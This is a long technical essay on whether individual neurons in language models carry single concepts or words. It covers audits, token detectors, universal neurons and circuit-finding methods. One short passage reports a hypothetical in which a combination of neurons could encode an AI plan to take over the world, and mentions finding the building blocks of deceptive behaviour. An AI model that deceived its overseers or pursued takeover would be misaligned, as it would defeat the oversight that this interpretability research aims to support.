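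The examples don't fit the idea of one neuron per group of words very well either. When Cammarata can't make sense of a neuron, he often asks how he would describe it if he couldn't use groups of nouns. He holds a version of the view that there is one neuron per concept. Even if that were true of every neuron in a model, the idea of one neuron per word would still be false.

### What the audits counted

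In 2023 Cammarata started a project at OpenAI in which GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of each neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older language model with 307,200 neurons. The researchers scored each explanation by how well it predicted the neuron's activations. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* reports that explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%.

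The share of variance captured is

1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from the mean activation)

Suppose a neuron's activation over 100 tokens is 10 on one token, "Titanic", 4 on nine tokens about other voyages, and 0 on the other 90. The explanation "the Titanic" predicts one 10 and ninety-nine 0s. Its squared errors add up to 9·4² = 144, and the squared differences from the mean add up to about 223, so it accounts for only about 35% of the variance. The neuron would fail a test that requires 50%, although one could reasonably say it has one central concept and responds more weakly to related ones.

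Cammarata has since re-examined GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools. Hindustan Times reports that he now thinks about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have just one main meaning. Sampling error is about 4 percentage points either way, too small to explain the difference from 1.7%, but the two audits were designed to answer different questions.

| Audit | Model | Units counted | Standard | Result |
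|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | GPT-2 XL | All 307,200 neurons | A short explanation captures over half the variance | 1.7% |
| Cammarata, 2026 | GPT-2 XL | 500 random neurons | One main meaning | About 70% |
| Cammarata, 2026 | Qwen3-32B | Neuron poles | One main job, often with small related offshoots | Roughly 90% |

In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) defines a pole as one sign of a neuron's activation. In a gated MLP block, a neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. At an activation of 3, the neuron adds three times its output weights to the residual stream, and at −3 it subtracts the same amount. In Qwen3-32B, a newer open model, he estimates that another 7% or so of poles have two related jobs and that he and his colleagues do not yet understand 2 to 4%.

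A neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct shows why the sign of an activation matters. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that it makes "John" more likely in a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. It does this when its activation is negative, which adds the opposite of its output weights. An automated description of when the neuron activates did not mention John.

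Counting a neuron's positive and negative poles separately makes it easier to find units with a single job. If a neuron is strongly positive for French and strongly negative for recipes, counting by pole gives two poles with one job each, while counting by neuron gives one neuron with two unrelated jobs. GPT-2 XL's neurons have essentially one pole, because the model's nonlinear function barely lets activations go below zero. The 70% and 90% figures therefore differ in what they count as well as in the model.

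*I Can See Everything* is broadly favorable to the essay but warns that the earlier figure of 1.7% and the newer figure of 90% are not directly comparable. The newer figures could still reflect a real improvement, since GPT-4 in 2023 was much less capable of investigating neurons than today's tools. Applying the 2023 scoring method to new explanations of the same GPT-2 XL neurons would show how much of the change comes from better explanations and how much from the looser scoring standard.

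### What the technical paper tested

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) supplies much of the testing that the essay lacked. Cammarata is one of its five authors. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, and used AI agents to run experiments on neurons and write descriptions of them. They then tested whether the descriptions predicted what the neurons did.

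A judge model given only a description of a neuron could tell passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. In another test, the researchers switched a neuron off, which damaged the model's predictions, and then replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description. This reversed 73% of the damage they considered reversible. The descriptions also let them write text that made neurons fire more strongly than any text in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, which would be hard to do with a badly wrong description.

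A judge can reach 95% accuracy more easily when the comparison passages are random, because random text is easy to rule out. The vague description "old ships" could work well for the Titanic neuron, since few random passages mention ships. High accuracy in a balanced test also doesn't mean that most of the judge's flags would be correct in ordinary text, where the neuron may rarely fire. If a neuron fires in 1 of every 10,000 passages, and the judge is right 95% of the time both when it fires and when it doesn't, then in a million passages the judge would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag about 50,000.

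The paper's conclusion is milder than the essay's title. Tigges and colleagues say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. They find that most neurons have only one kind of role, or one whose effect is by far the largest, and that the rest have a few kinds. They determine a neuron's role by tracing which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, and treat the similarity of the texts that activate it as a secondary question.

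Their results also mainly concern strong activations, roughly the top and bottom 3%. They justify this by showing that removing the weakest 92.2% of activations in the model's selected experts increased its prediction loss by only 2.9%. However, inneratom-ai notes that all the sparsity figures come from a single model, and tested 23 open models with the same limit on the loss. Google's Gemma 3 models had to keep between 21.5% and 37.9% of their neurons for each token, compared with 7.8% in the Goodfire study. Weak activations evidently matter more in some models, so describing only the strongest ones may leave out more of what a neuron does in those models.

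### How loose is "one main job"?

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay's standard for a single meaning is too loose. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him, and that he finds the work interesting but doesn't think it significantly changes the overall picture.

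Cammarata concedes much of this in the essay. He says the share of neurons with one job depends on how many weak activations an audit includes and on what counts as one thing, such as whether closely related idioms in two languages do. He included a percentage partly because early reviewers wanted a rough number, but he thinks the reason things share a neuron matters more. If a neuron has two or three meanings, he suggests considering them one group, because the network treats them as similar.

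This reasonably answers whether neurons are arbitrary mixtures, but not whether each neuron has one concept. The history of a neuron that responds to both "iy" and "do it yourself" is understandable, but a researcher who knew only about "iy" would not predict the response to "do it yourself". Cammarata also says that in small samples he has examined more closely, about 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures when only strong activations are considered. That could be true even if many of them responded to several concepts.

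He argues that "polysemantic" often describes the observer more than the neuron, because it means only that nobody has found a good explanation yet. The cause might be poor tools or a network that learned badly, and he doesn't rule out superposition. The V shape and the Base64 strings show that observers miss patterns, but they can also see patterns that aren't there. Someone who counts every unexplained neuron as a failure of imagination could never find a truly polysemantic one.

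Shone and Dunlap, working in a fellowship program at Anthropic, provide some support from outside Goodfire. They looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. The "John" neuron looks much more coherent when judged by its output, since a password cracker and a Gospel share little except the name. But their figure only covers what a neuron adds at one moment, so it doesn't show that the neuron has the same role in every context.

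### From labels to circuits

Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarizes two further objections reported in MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay is little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, put the share of a leading model's internal workings that researchers understand at under 0.01%.

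Potts's criticism that the essay is a hunch was fair in October, and Cammarata himself had called it a working hypothesis. The November paper partly answers the criticism by testing descriptions against what neurons do. But its main evidence comes from one model with 35 billion parameters, while the essay's claims cover models with up to trillions.

Hilton's objection would apply even if every neuron had a perfect label, because labels don't explain how neurons interact. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers of 6,400 neurons, and each neuron can affect any neuron in a later layer through the residual stream. That allows 6,400² × (48 × 47 / 2), or about 46 billion, pairwise interactions between layers. Most of these may be negligible, but labels alone can't show which ones matter.

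Cammarata replies that understanding compounds, because each neuron that researchers explain limits the plausible explanations of the neurons connected to it, as each answer in a crossword limits the words that cross it. He also expects larger models to have narrower, more recognizable neurons, so mapping the whole network may be easier than mapping one part. He calls the last step of the argument, that this could be most of what interpretability needs, highly speculative.

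Independent evidence suggests that circuits made of neurons need not be unmanageably large. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as sparse autoencoders do. One of their tests was subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "are" after "the keys". According to the summary in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026), the neuron circuits were about as small as the autoencoder circuits and reproduced the model's behavior about as well. This makes the program more plausible, but agreement is a simple task, so the result is little guide to how much of a frontier model researchers could explain in the same way.

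Another problem is that a concept could well consist of a combination of neurons whose individual labels give no hint of it. In a deliberately absurd example reported by Hindustan Times, Nanda worries that a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. Cammarata thinks deception is a useful starting idea, but that the building blocks behind deceptive behavior probably have a finer structure that researchers will discover only by examining them. Even on his account, a concept that matters to people need not have its own neuron.

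### A blinded test

Cammarata's claim of one central concept per neuron allows for offshoots, so a neuron that responds to two things would not refute it. The claim would be false if a large share of randomly chosen neurons had strong activations that fell into several groups, and knowing one group did not help anyone recognize the others.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) tested 100 randomly chosen neurons by having GPT-4o-mini describe the contexts in which each was most active. Using only each neuron's description, the same model then sorted 20 new examples by whether the neuron was active, as it was in half of them. It was right 86.6% of the time for a transformer designed to have few active neurons. This was 43% better than for an ordinary transformer with similar prediction loss, which implies that the ordinary one scored about 61%. Guessing would give 50%, so the result gives little support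 for one central concept per neuron in ordinary transformers, though a stronger model might have written better descriptions.

The test would need two changes to test Cammarata's claim directly. A description such as "French text or recipes" could pass even though it names two concepts, so the describer should see only one group of a neuron's strong contexts and the judge should have to recognize the others. The silent examples should also include near misses, such as other ships for the Titanic neuron. A neuron with one central concept should still pass. The "iy" neuron would probably fail if the describer never saw "diy", and it should, because an understandable chain of associations is not one concept.

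An audit that relies on human or AI raters should also include fake neurons, each made by mixing the strong contexts of two real neurons chosen at random. The raters should not know which are fake. If s is the true share of neurons with one main job, a is the share of those that raters correctly recognize, and f is the share of mixtures that they wrongly accept as having one job, the audit will report

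s·a + (1 − s)·f

Suppose raters recognize 95% of the single-job neurons, and the audit reports that 90% of all neurons have a single job. The true share is about 94% if the raters also accept 10% of the mixtures as single-job neurons, but only about 67% if they find a common theme in 80% of the mixtures.

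## Which words and phrases single neurons respond to

Some neurons in language models respond almost entirely to one word. The number depends on how strict the test is, and on whether a neuron for "dog" should fire when the word appears in the input or when the model is about to output it.

### Testing for a word neuron

A word neuron should fire whenever its word occurs and only then. A neuron can meet one of these requirements and fail the other, so the test needs two rates:

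recall = firings on the word / occurrences of the word

precision = firings on the word / all of the neuron's firings

Suppose "dog" occurs 1,000 times in a text of 10 million tokens, and a neuron fires 2,000 times, 900 of them on "dog". It fires on 90% of the occurrences of "dog" (its recall), but only 45% of its firings are on "dog" (its precision). Although that precision is 4,500 times the 0.01% expected from random firing, the neuron isn't a dog neuron, because more than half of its firings are on other tokens.

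Precision and recall both depend on the activation threshold for counting a neuron as firing. With a higher threshold, the same neuron might fire 800 times, 720 of them on "dog", for a precision of 90% and a recall of 72%. In a gated MLP block, a neuron's positive and negative activations need separate tests.

What a neuron seems to respond to also depends on the text used to test it. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) describes a neuron that seemed to respond to horse racing. When researchers generated new sentences to test it, they found that it responded to racing in general.

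Gurnee and colleagues had a similar problem with a neuron for the titles of scientific papers. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was above 0.95 on their test set (the "dog" neuron would score 0.6). But in raw counts, paper titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were on section titles, which are so rare in random text that they barely affected the score.

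### Token detectors in OPT

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, ran a strict version of this test on OPT, a family of Meta models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They ran more than 5 million tokens of text through the models and recorded which neurons fired. OPT uses ReLU, so a neuron fires whenever its activation is above 0.

A neuron counted as a token detector only if it fired on at least 95% of the occurrences of each of its tokens, of which it could have at most five, and those tokens accounted for at least 95% of its firings. The researchers ignored the marker at the start of each text because many neurons fire mostly on it.

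The largest model had 5,351 token detectors, which together covered more than 10,000 tokens. It has about 2.4 million neurons and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so roughly 0.2% of its neurons covered a fifth of its vocabulary. Most detectors responded to several variants of one word, for example with and without a capital letter or a preceding space. For some words, then, the model comes close to literally having one neuron per word.

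Larger models had more token detectors than smaller ones. In the largest model, no layer covered more than about 1,500 tokens, and each layer mostly covered tokens that the layers below it did not. The pattern was similar for sequences of two or three tokens.

Many other neurons in the first half of the model never fired. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% did not fire over 20 million tokens. Some may respond to inputs too rare to appear in that text. A phrase that occurs once in 100 million tokens has about an 82% chance of being absent from a text of 20 million tokens.

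Some neurons responded to position in the text, regardless of the words. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten neurons each fired only at certain positions, and together they covered every position.

It's unclear how far these numbers apply to current models. The 350-million-parameter version of OPT had no silent neurons and no such specialization, apparently because it applies LayerNorm after each block instead of before it. If the placement of LayerNorm can remove the pattern, replacing ReLU with a gated block could also change it.

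### Why phrases share neurons

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token sequences. Most never occur, but common phrases still far outnumber the neurons in a layer.

In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues searched the Pythia models for neurons that respond to any of 21 compound words, such as "social security". They used sparse probing, which trains a simple classifier to detect a feature from at most k neurons. With k = 1, it finds the single neuron that best indicates the feature.

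For each compound, the researchers found many neurons that almost perfectly separated it from phrases sharing one of its words. A "social security" neuron, for instance, might not fire on "social media" or "home security". But on ordinary text, the same neurons fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to "prime factors" and also to the beginning of "International Covenant". When they searched 10 billion tokens for its strongest activations, 16 of the top 20 were inside German words beginning with "Schönhe". Anyone who looked only at those 20 would have missed its response to "prime factors". A fair test of whether a neuron responds only to one phrase therefore needs ordinary text as well as similar phrases.

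Several such neurons together can still identify a phrase. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer whose summed activation separated "social security" almost perfectly from all other observed token combinations. The invented numbers below show how this can work.

| Phrase just read | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| social security | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| prime factors | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
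| red tape | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| hot dog | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Each neuron responds more strongly to some other phrase than to "social security", so none of them passes the word test. But only "social security" activates all three, so a later layer can detect it by checking whether their activations sum to more than 2.5. This works well for phrases because only one two-token phrase can end at each position. Two of them therefore can't be active at the same position and look like a third, as two features could in the pentagon.

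The two 2023 studies are probably both right about early layers, even though one found dedicated neurons there and the other found shared ones. Tokens are few enough that many of them can have a dedicated neuron in a large model, but there are too many phrases for that. The OPT detectors were also most common in the 66-billion-parameter model, which is nearly ten times the size of the largest Pythia model in the other study.

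### Neurons for French and for Go code

Sparse probing also found neurons that respond to particular kinds of text. One Pythia neuron fired on almost all tokens in French passages and few others. Another fired on the word "return" in Go but not in other programming languages, and a third responded to US patent documents.

None of these is a word neuron. Even the Go neuron has poor recall for "return", because it doesn't fire on the word anywhere else. All three fit the idea of one neuron per concept much better, though the concepts aren't exactly the ones a person would choose. For example, the French neuron also fired on French names in text written in other languages, and many neurons for code stopped firing inside comments.

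Switching off the French neuron in the smallest model increased prediction loss on French text by 8% and had almost no effect on other text. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, switching off one such neuron increased the loss by only 0.2%. Gurnee and colleagues think these neurons are probably monosemantic but stress that this is extremely difficult to prove, because a neuron could also respond to something so rare that no sample includes it.

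Probing also found neurons that almost matched a grammatical category. One in the largest model fired on every passive verb, but also on neighboring prepositions and some participles, so it had high recall but low precision for passive verbs. Another, with high precision but low recall for verbs, fired on most of them but not on passive ones.

### Neurons that recur across training runs

If a neuron represents something important in language, a second model trained on the same text might develop a similar one. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, using five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting points. They ran 100 million tokens through the models and, for each neuron, found the neuron in every other model whose activations correlated most with its own.

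They then repeated the search after randomly rotating the other model's neurons, to see how good a match they would find if the individual neurons had no special significance. The difference is the excess correlation:

excess correlation = correlation with the best match − correlation with the best match after rotation

A neuron with correlations of 0.8 and 0.2 scores 0.6. The researchers averaged each neuron's score over the other four models and called the neuron universal if its average was above 0.5.

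In the medium-sized GPT-2, only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.27%) were universal. The share was 4.16% in the small GPT-2 and 1.26% in a Pythia model. These percentages depend heavily on the threshold. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on five small GPT-2 models. Three-quarters of the way through training, 11.3% of neurons were universal at a threshold of 0.4, 5.7% at 0.5 and 2.4% at 0.6.

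The most common universal neurons in the 2024 study fired approximately when the current token was a particular word or part of a word, and most were in the first two layers. For 18 of the 26 letters, a neuron responded most strongly to the letter by itself and more weakly to tokens beginning with it. Other neurons responded to medical text, to places in Japan, or to any token that followed a comma.

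Gurnee and colleagues take the low total as evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most of what a model does. That seems a little too strong, because two models could represent the same concepts but divide them differently. One model might have a single neuron for athletes, while another has separate neurons for footballers and swimmers. None of these neurons would have a close match in the other model, even though all of them would be easy to interpret.

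### Detecting a word and promoting it

The neurons that Voita and colleagues counted fire on a word the model has just read. Other neurons fire just before a word and raise its logit. The two are easy to confuse because either can look like "the neuron for *an*".

GPT-2 Large has a well-known example of the second kind in one of its last layers. Given a prompt ending "I climbed up the apple tree and picked", the model assigned "an" a probability of 64%. With "lemon" in place of "apple", the most likely next word was "a". Researchers then copied a single neuron's activation from the apple prompt into the lemon prompt, which restored half of the original difference between the logits of "an" and "a". The neuron's output weights point strongly toward the token "an", so it raises that token's logit directly.

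This neuron fires on "picked" and other words that come before "an", so it would fail completely as a detector of "an" itself. It is much better at indicating when the model will predict "an". The stronger its activation, the more often "an" was the most likely next token, and at the highest activations it always was.

Judging the "an" neuron by whether "an" actually appears next in the text would be unfair. In a sample of about 10 million tokens, "an" occurred 12,000 times, but the model ranked it as the most likely next token only 1,500 times. Even a neuron that fired exactly when the model ranked "an" first would have a recall of at most 12.5%.

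Detectors and promoters can have opposite effects on the same word. Voita and colleagues reported that more than 80% of the token detectors in OPT lowered the logit of the token they detected. A typical "dog" detector would make "dog" less likely to come next and words such as "barked" more likely. This makes sense because a word rarely follows itself.

The 2024 study of GPT-2 also found suppression neurons, which fire before a word and lower its logit. Some lower the logits of years such as "1970", even though they fire more often when the next token is a year. A researcher who looked only at their activations would think that they help the model write years. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that these neurons fire when a year is plausible but uncertain, and that they make the model's prediction less confident.

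Researchers can quickly find promoters and suppressors by applying the logit lens to a neuron's output weights and seeing which tokens get the largest scores, positive or negative. In a late layer of Llama-3.2-1B, four of the first 20 neurons had a largest score of about 0.19 or more. Their top tokens were almost all spellings of "coming", "St", "det" and "for". Most of the others scored around 0.1 or less, and their top tokens usually had little in common.

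*Flash Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar search of all 458,752 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, based on one set of their input weights. One neuron stood out for "dog", but it also scored highly for "puppy" and for "dog" in other languages. Another stood out for "California", and also for "Sacramento" and "LA". These look more like neurons for small groups of related words than for single words. The method doesn't measure how often a neuron fires, so it can't be used to calculate the neuron's precision or recall.

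### Why word-like neurons are near the input and output

At the input, the residual stream holds little except the current token's embedding. A neuron can detect a token with one dot product, as the hand-built "dog" neuron did. In the first layer of the Pythia models, the MLP block receives no information about earlier tokens, so its neurons can respond only to the current token.

A neuron near the output can promote a word by adding that word's unembedding column to the residual stream, since few later layers can change the result. In Llama-3.2-1B, the neurons whose output weights pointed most strongly toward particular tokens were mostly in the later layers.

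A neuron for French text or Go code needs information from several tokens, which attention has to gather first. The neuron is also more useful if many later layers can use its output. Both reasons favor the middle layers, where researchers using sparse probing found most of these neurons. Voita and colleagues add that the number of words and short phrases is limited, but there are too many fine-grained meanings for each to have its own neuron.

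Earlier work on other kinds of language model found much the same order. Sajjad and colleagues report in their survey that neurons in lower layers respond mostly to words and parts of words, while those in higher layers respond to grammar that depends on longer stretches of text. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2023 study that used patterns of tokens to predict when neurons would fire. The predictions had high precision and recall in early layers, but both fell gradually in later ones. The study used an uncommon type of model whose neurons are easier to interpret.

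In newer models, neurons in early and late layers also act differently on what they detect. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, compared the input and output weights of neurons in 12 models, including versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5. A neuron whose input and output weights point the same way adds more of what it detects to the residual stream, while one whose weights point in opposite directions removes some of it. In all 12 models, the typical neuron tended to add in the early and middle layers and to remove in the last layers.

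The 2025 study suggests that the early neurons add related information about a concept, such as "Dublin" after "Ireland", while the late ones refine the model's next-word prediction. The early OPT detectors that suppress their own tokens don't fit this pattern, but they are a tiny minority, and the study describes the typical neuron.

Some of the difference between layers could come from the methods. The logit lens is less reliable in earlier layers, so it probably misses some word neurons there. The 2024 study classified universal neurons with several hundred automated tests, many for simple properties of tokens. Its researchers acknowledge that topics are much harder to test for, so they may have missed many interpretable neurons in the middle layers.

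### How many words share a neuron

A token detector in OPT responds to at most five tokens, which are usually variants of one word. The neurons for compound words respond to many unrelated phrases, and the French neuron responds to thousands of words, all of them French. There is no typical number of words per neuron, and a neuron that responds to many words isn't necessarily polysemantic.

Some neurons in newer models still respond to unrelated kinds of text. *DUNE* (2026) describes three neurons in a Gemma 3 model with 270 million parameters. One responds to both web styling and conversational prose, another to passages about chemistry, biology and software, and the third to mathematical notation and everyday prose. The paper's method split each neuron into 19 to 24 narrower units. These three neurons are illustrations, so they don't show how common such mixtures are, and a larger model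 may have fewer mixed neurons.

*NeuronScope* (2026) also treats many neurons as responding to several distinct patterns, and uses language models to describe each pattern separately. Cammarata's audits suggest otherwise, but they test whether a neuron has one main function, which can involve any number of words. Other neurons respond to a single word only in some contexts. For example, the descriptions that Arora and colleagues list for neuron poles include "to" and "you" after particular kinds of text.

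Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, measured how much overlap there is between the neurons that respond most strongly to different categories of text. To compare positive and negative film reviews, they ranked neurons in GPT-2 by how strongly each kind of review activated them and took the top 30% from each ranking. More than 60% of the neurons in one group were also in the other, whereas two random groups of that size would share about 30%.

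This is weak evidence about words because what they call neurons are coordinates of the residual stream, so the overlap depends on the choice of axes. Their categories are also whole texts. Positive and negative reviews are both in English and about films, so one would expect the same coordinates to be highly active for both.

They also found that a shared neuron may have different activations for different categories. Suppose a neuron averages 2 on business news and 4 on technology news, and usually stays within 0.5 of each average. An activation of 4.1 then clearly suggests technology. When they tried to remove one category from a model, changing only the activations in that category's range did up to 25 percentage points less damage to other categories than switching the neurons off entirely.

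A test that records only whether a neuron fired would miss this difference. But later layers can't easily respond to only a middle range of the neuron's activation, as with the neuron for French, German and Spanish described earlier.

### How many neurons share a word

Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, or about 3.6 neurons per token. It could have one neuron for each token, if these were spread over several layers, and still have most of its neurons left for other things. If models don't have a neuron for every token, a shortage of neurons alone can't explain it.

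Many of the universal word neurons in GPT-2 had near duplicates that fired on the same word. Common words such as "on" have up to four variants, each with its own token, depending on capitalization and whether a space comes first. The duplicates sometimes responded differently to these variants. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that such neurons add information that the embedding lacks.

The researchers were surprised to find several neurons responding to the same word, because one neuron with larger output weights could apparently do the same work. When they compared the neurons' weights, they found very few exact copies. The neurons may therefore respond to the same common word but to different rare ones, or they may make slightly different errors that partly cancel out when the model adds their outputs. If the first explanation is right, a word can have several neurons that respond to it,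 each of which also responds to other words.

A token can also have more than one promoter. The "an" neuron in GPT-2 Large has the strongest connection to that token, but several others also promote it. These other neurons may explain some cases where the model predicts "an" while the main neuron is only weakly active.

The number of neurons also seems to depend on the kind of word and on how the model processes text. In their survey, Sajjad and colleagues cite work on translation models that found few neurons involved for small, fixed groups of words, such as articles and the months of the year, and many for nouns. Another study they cite found that two units were enough to identify a grammatical property in fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector. Identifying it with the same accuracy in BERT, whose vectors depend on context, took up to 35.

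Common words may involve fewer neurons than rare ones. Saphra and Lopez (2019), in *Sparsity Emerges Naturally in Neural Language Models*, measured how concentrated a vector is by dividing its length by the sum of the absolute values of its entries. The vector (1, 0) scores 1, while (1, 1) scores about 0.71. In a recurrent language model with 200 units per layer, words that appeared more often in the training text had more concentrated vectors. This could mean that frequent words get their own units, or that a few units respond to all frequent words.

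## Whether single neurons carry the computation

A neuron can fire on every "dog" and still have no effect on the model's output. If we set the output weights of the hand-built "dog" neuron to (0, 0), it still passes the word test perfectly, because it fires on every "dog" and on nothing else, but deleting it would not change the output.

In 2022, Antverg and Belinkov distinguished the information a model encodes from the information it uses. A neuron's response can show only that the model encodes the information. To test whether the model uses it, researchers have to change the neuron's activation and check whether the output changes.

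### Switching off, boosting and swapping

With its original output weights of (1, 0), the "dog" neuron affects how likely the toy model thinks "slept" is.

| Current word | Change to the neuron | Activation | Probability of "slept" |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | None | 1 | 98% |
| dog | Switch it off | 0 | 87% |
| dog | Double it | 2 | 99.7% |
| cat | None | 0 | 53% |
| cat | Swap in its value from "dog" | 1 | 95% |

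Switching the neuron off tests whether the prediction depends on it. Boosting its activation, also called steering, tests whether a stronger activation pushes the output further in the same direction. Replacing its activation with the value it takes on another input tests whether the neuron carries the difference between the two inputs, while keeping the activation at a value that really occurs.

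A neuron whose activation is usually close to 2 may never be at 0 in ordinary text, so setting it to 0 could make later layers respond unpredictably. Many researchers therefore replace the activation with its average over a set of texts, a method called mean ablation.

A failed test is harder to interpret than a successful one, because a neuron can contribute to a prediction even if removing it doesn't change that prediction. Suppose "barked" scores 3 logits higher than the next most likely word, and two neurons each add 2 to that lead. With either neuron removed, "barked" still leads by 1, so each neuron looks unnecessary. With both removed, it trails by 1. Boosting a neuron can also mislead, because ten times the normal activation may have effects that the neuron never has in ordinary use.

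### Testing GPT-4's descriptions

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) checked 300 of the neuron descriptions that GPT-4 wrote for OpenAI's 2023 audit of GPT-2 XL. All 300 had scored at least 0.8 in the audit, which put them in the top 0.6%.

For each description, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit it and put each one in a sentence. The researchers also searched a large corpus for text on which the neuron fired, and GPT-3.5 judged whether that text fit the description. On average, neurons fired on 64% of the phrases that fit their descriptions, and only 50% of the text that made them fire matched the description. A neuron described as firing on reflexive pronouns fired on "themselves" but not on "herself", and also fired in a sentence about a doorknob.

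The original scores didn't reveal these errors because each score came from just ten passages, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" but its description is "2000 and 2001". If 1% of passages contain "2001", the chance of finding it in at least one of the five random passages is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. The wrong description would get a perfect score about 95% of the time.

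Huang and colleagues trained a linear classifier to recognize each concept from groups of neurons with similar descriptions. Its F1 score rose from 0.60 with one neuron to 0.73 with 16. But with random neurons from a layer, it rose from 0.29 with one to 0.69 with 16. Information about a concept seems to be spread widely enough that a classifier can recover much of it from almost any 16 neurons, though this still shows only what the model encodes, not what it uses in its computation.

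To test whether a model uses a neuron for the concept in its description, researchers chose tasks that depend on that concept, such as completing "The year after 2023 is" for a neuron described as representing years. They then replaced the neuron's value with its value from a different input, such as one with "college" in place of the year. If the neuron alone carried the concept of a year, the model should respond as it does to the other input. They found no evidence that the neurons carried the concepts in their descriptions.

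This test is demanding because one neuron has to carry the whole concept. If four neurons carried it together, each would fail the test, even if all four mattered. The result is therefore strong evidence against one neuron per concept in GPT-2 XL, at least as GPT-4 described the concepts, but only weak evidence against neurons having any role.

### Finding neurons by their effects

Huang and colleagues started with well-described neurons and tested their effects, whereas Arora and colleagues first found the neurons with the largest effects on a task and then read their descriptions.

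Their main task was subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Each example is a pair of inputs, such as "The parents", which needs "are", and "The parent", which needs "is". They measured the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct verb minus that of the wrong one. To estimate a neuron's contribution, called its attribution, they used

attribution = (activation on the first input − activation on the second) × (change in logit difference per unit of activation)

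Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 after "The parents" and 1 after "The parent", and each extra unit of activation adds 0.5 to the logit difference. Its attribution is (3 − 1) × 0.5 = 1. A neuron that responds strongly to plurals but has no effect on the verb has an attribution of 0, as does one that affects the verb but responds equally to both inputs.

The effect per unit of activation can change between the two activations. Integrated gradients, a standard method, averages the effect over several points between them. Arora and colleagues got better results with RelP, which holds the network's nonlinear parts fixed at their values for that input. RelP also halves the effect wherever a gated block multiplies two numbers. Without the halving, a product such as 2 × 3 = 6 would count twice, because each factor would get credit for the full 6. RelP needs one backward pass through the network,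 whereas their version of integrated gradients needed ten.

Attribution is only an estimate, so they tested the chosen neurons, or circuit, by changing the real model. They replaced the activation of every other MLP neuron with its average and measured

faithfulness = (score with the circuit intact − score with all neurons replaced) / (score of the full model − score with all neurons replaced)

They then replaced only the circuit's neurons. The same fraction, which they call completeness, should now be close to 0. Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the full model, 0 with all neurons replaced, 3.8 with only the circuit intact and 0.2 with only the circuit replaced. The circuit has a faithfulness of 0.95 and a completeness of 0.05.

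Arora and colleagues chose neurons using 300 pairs of inputs for each of four sentence types and tested them on 40 other pairs. They say a circuit of about 100 neurons is enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect scores on both measures. They count the same neuron at two positions in the sentence as two, but the total is still a tiny share of the model's neurons.

### What "as sparse as" means

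When Arora and colleagues call neurons as sparse as autoencoder features, they are comparing how many neurons and how many features a circuit needs for the same faithfulness and completeness. The comparison doesn't measure how many things each neuron or feature responds to.

Earlier comparisons made neurons look much worse, largely because they used the MLP block's output, where the second weight matrix has already mixed the neurons together. Circuits built from those outputs were about 100 times larger. Using the neurons' own activations instead closed most of the gap, and RelP closed the rest. Neurons are also part of the model itself, so using them avoids an autoencoder's approximation error.

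A short list of neurons doesn't imply one neuron per concept, because several neurons can share a concept and each can take part in others. No single neuron determines whether the verb is singular or plural in sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars". The three largest attributions were 0.15, 0.11 and 0.09 at "secretaries", and 0.52, 0.36 and 0.27 at "cars", the word just before the verb.

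Some of these neurons had clear roles, such as one that fired on plural nouns in several languages. Others were more mixed. One neuron's negative pole fired on plural subjects in English, while its positive pole fired, less cleanly, on Spanish and Portuguese forms of "to be able to". Grammatical number might connect the two, but someone who knew about only one pole would be unlikely to predict the other.

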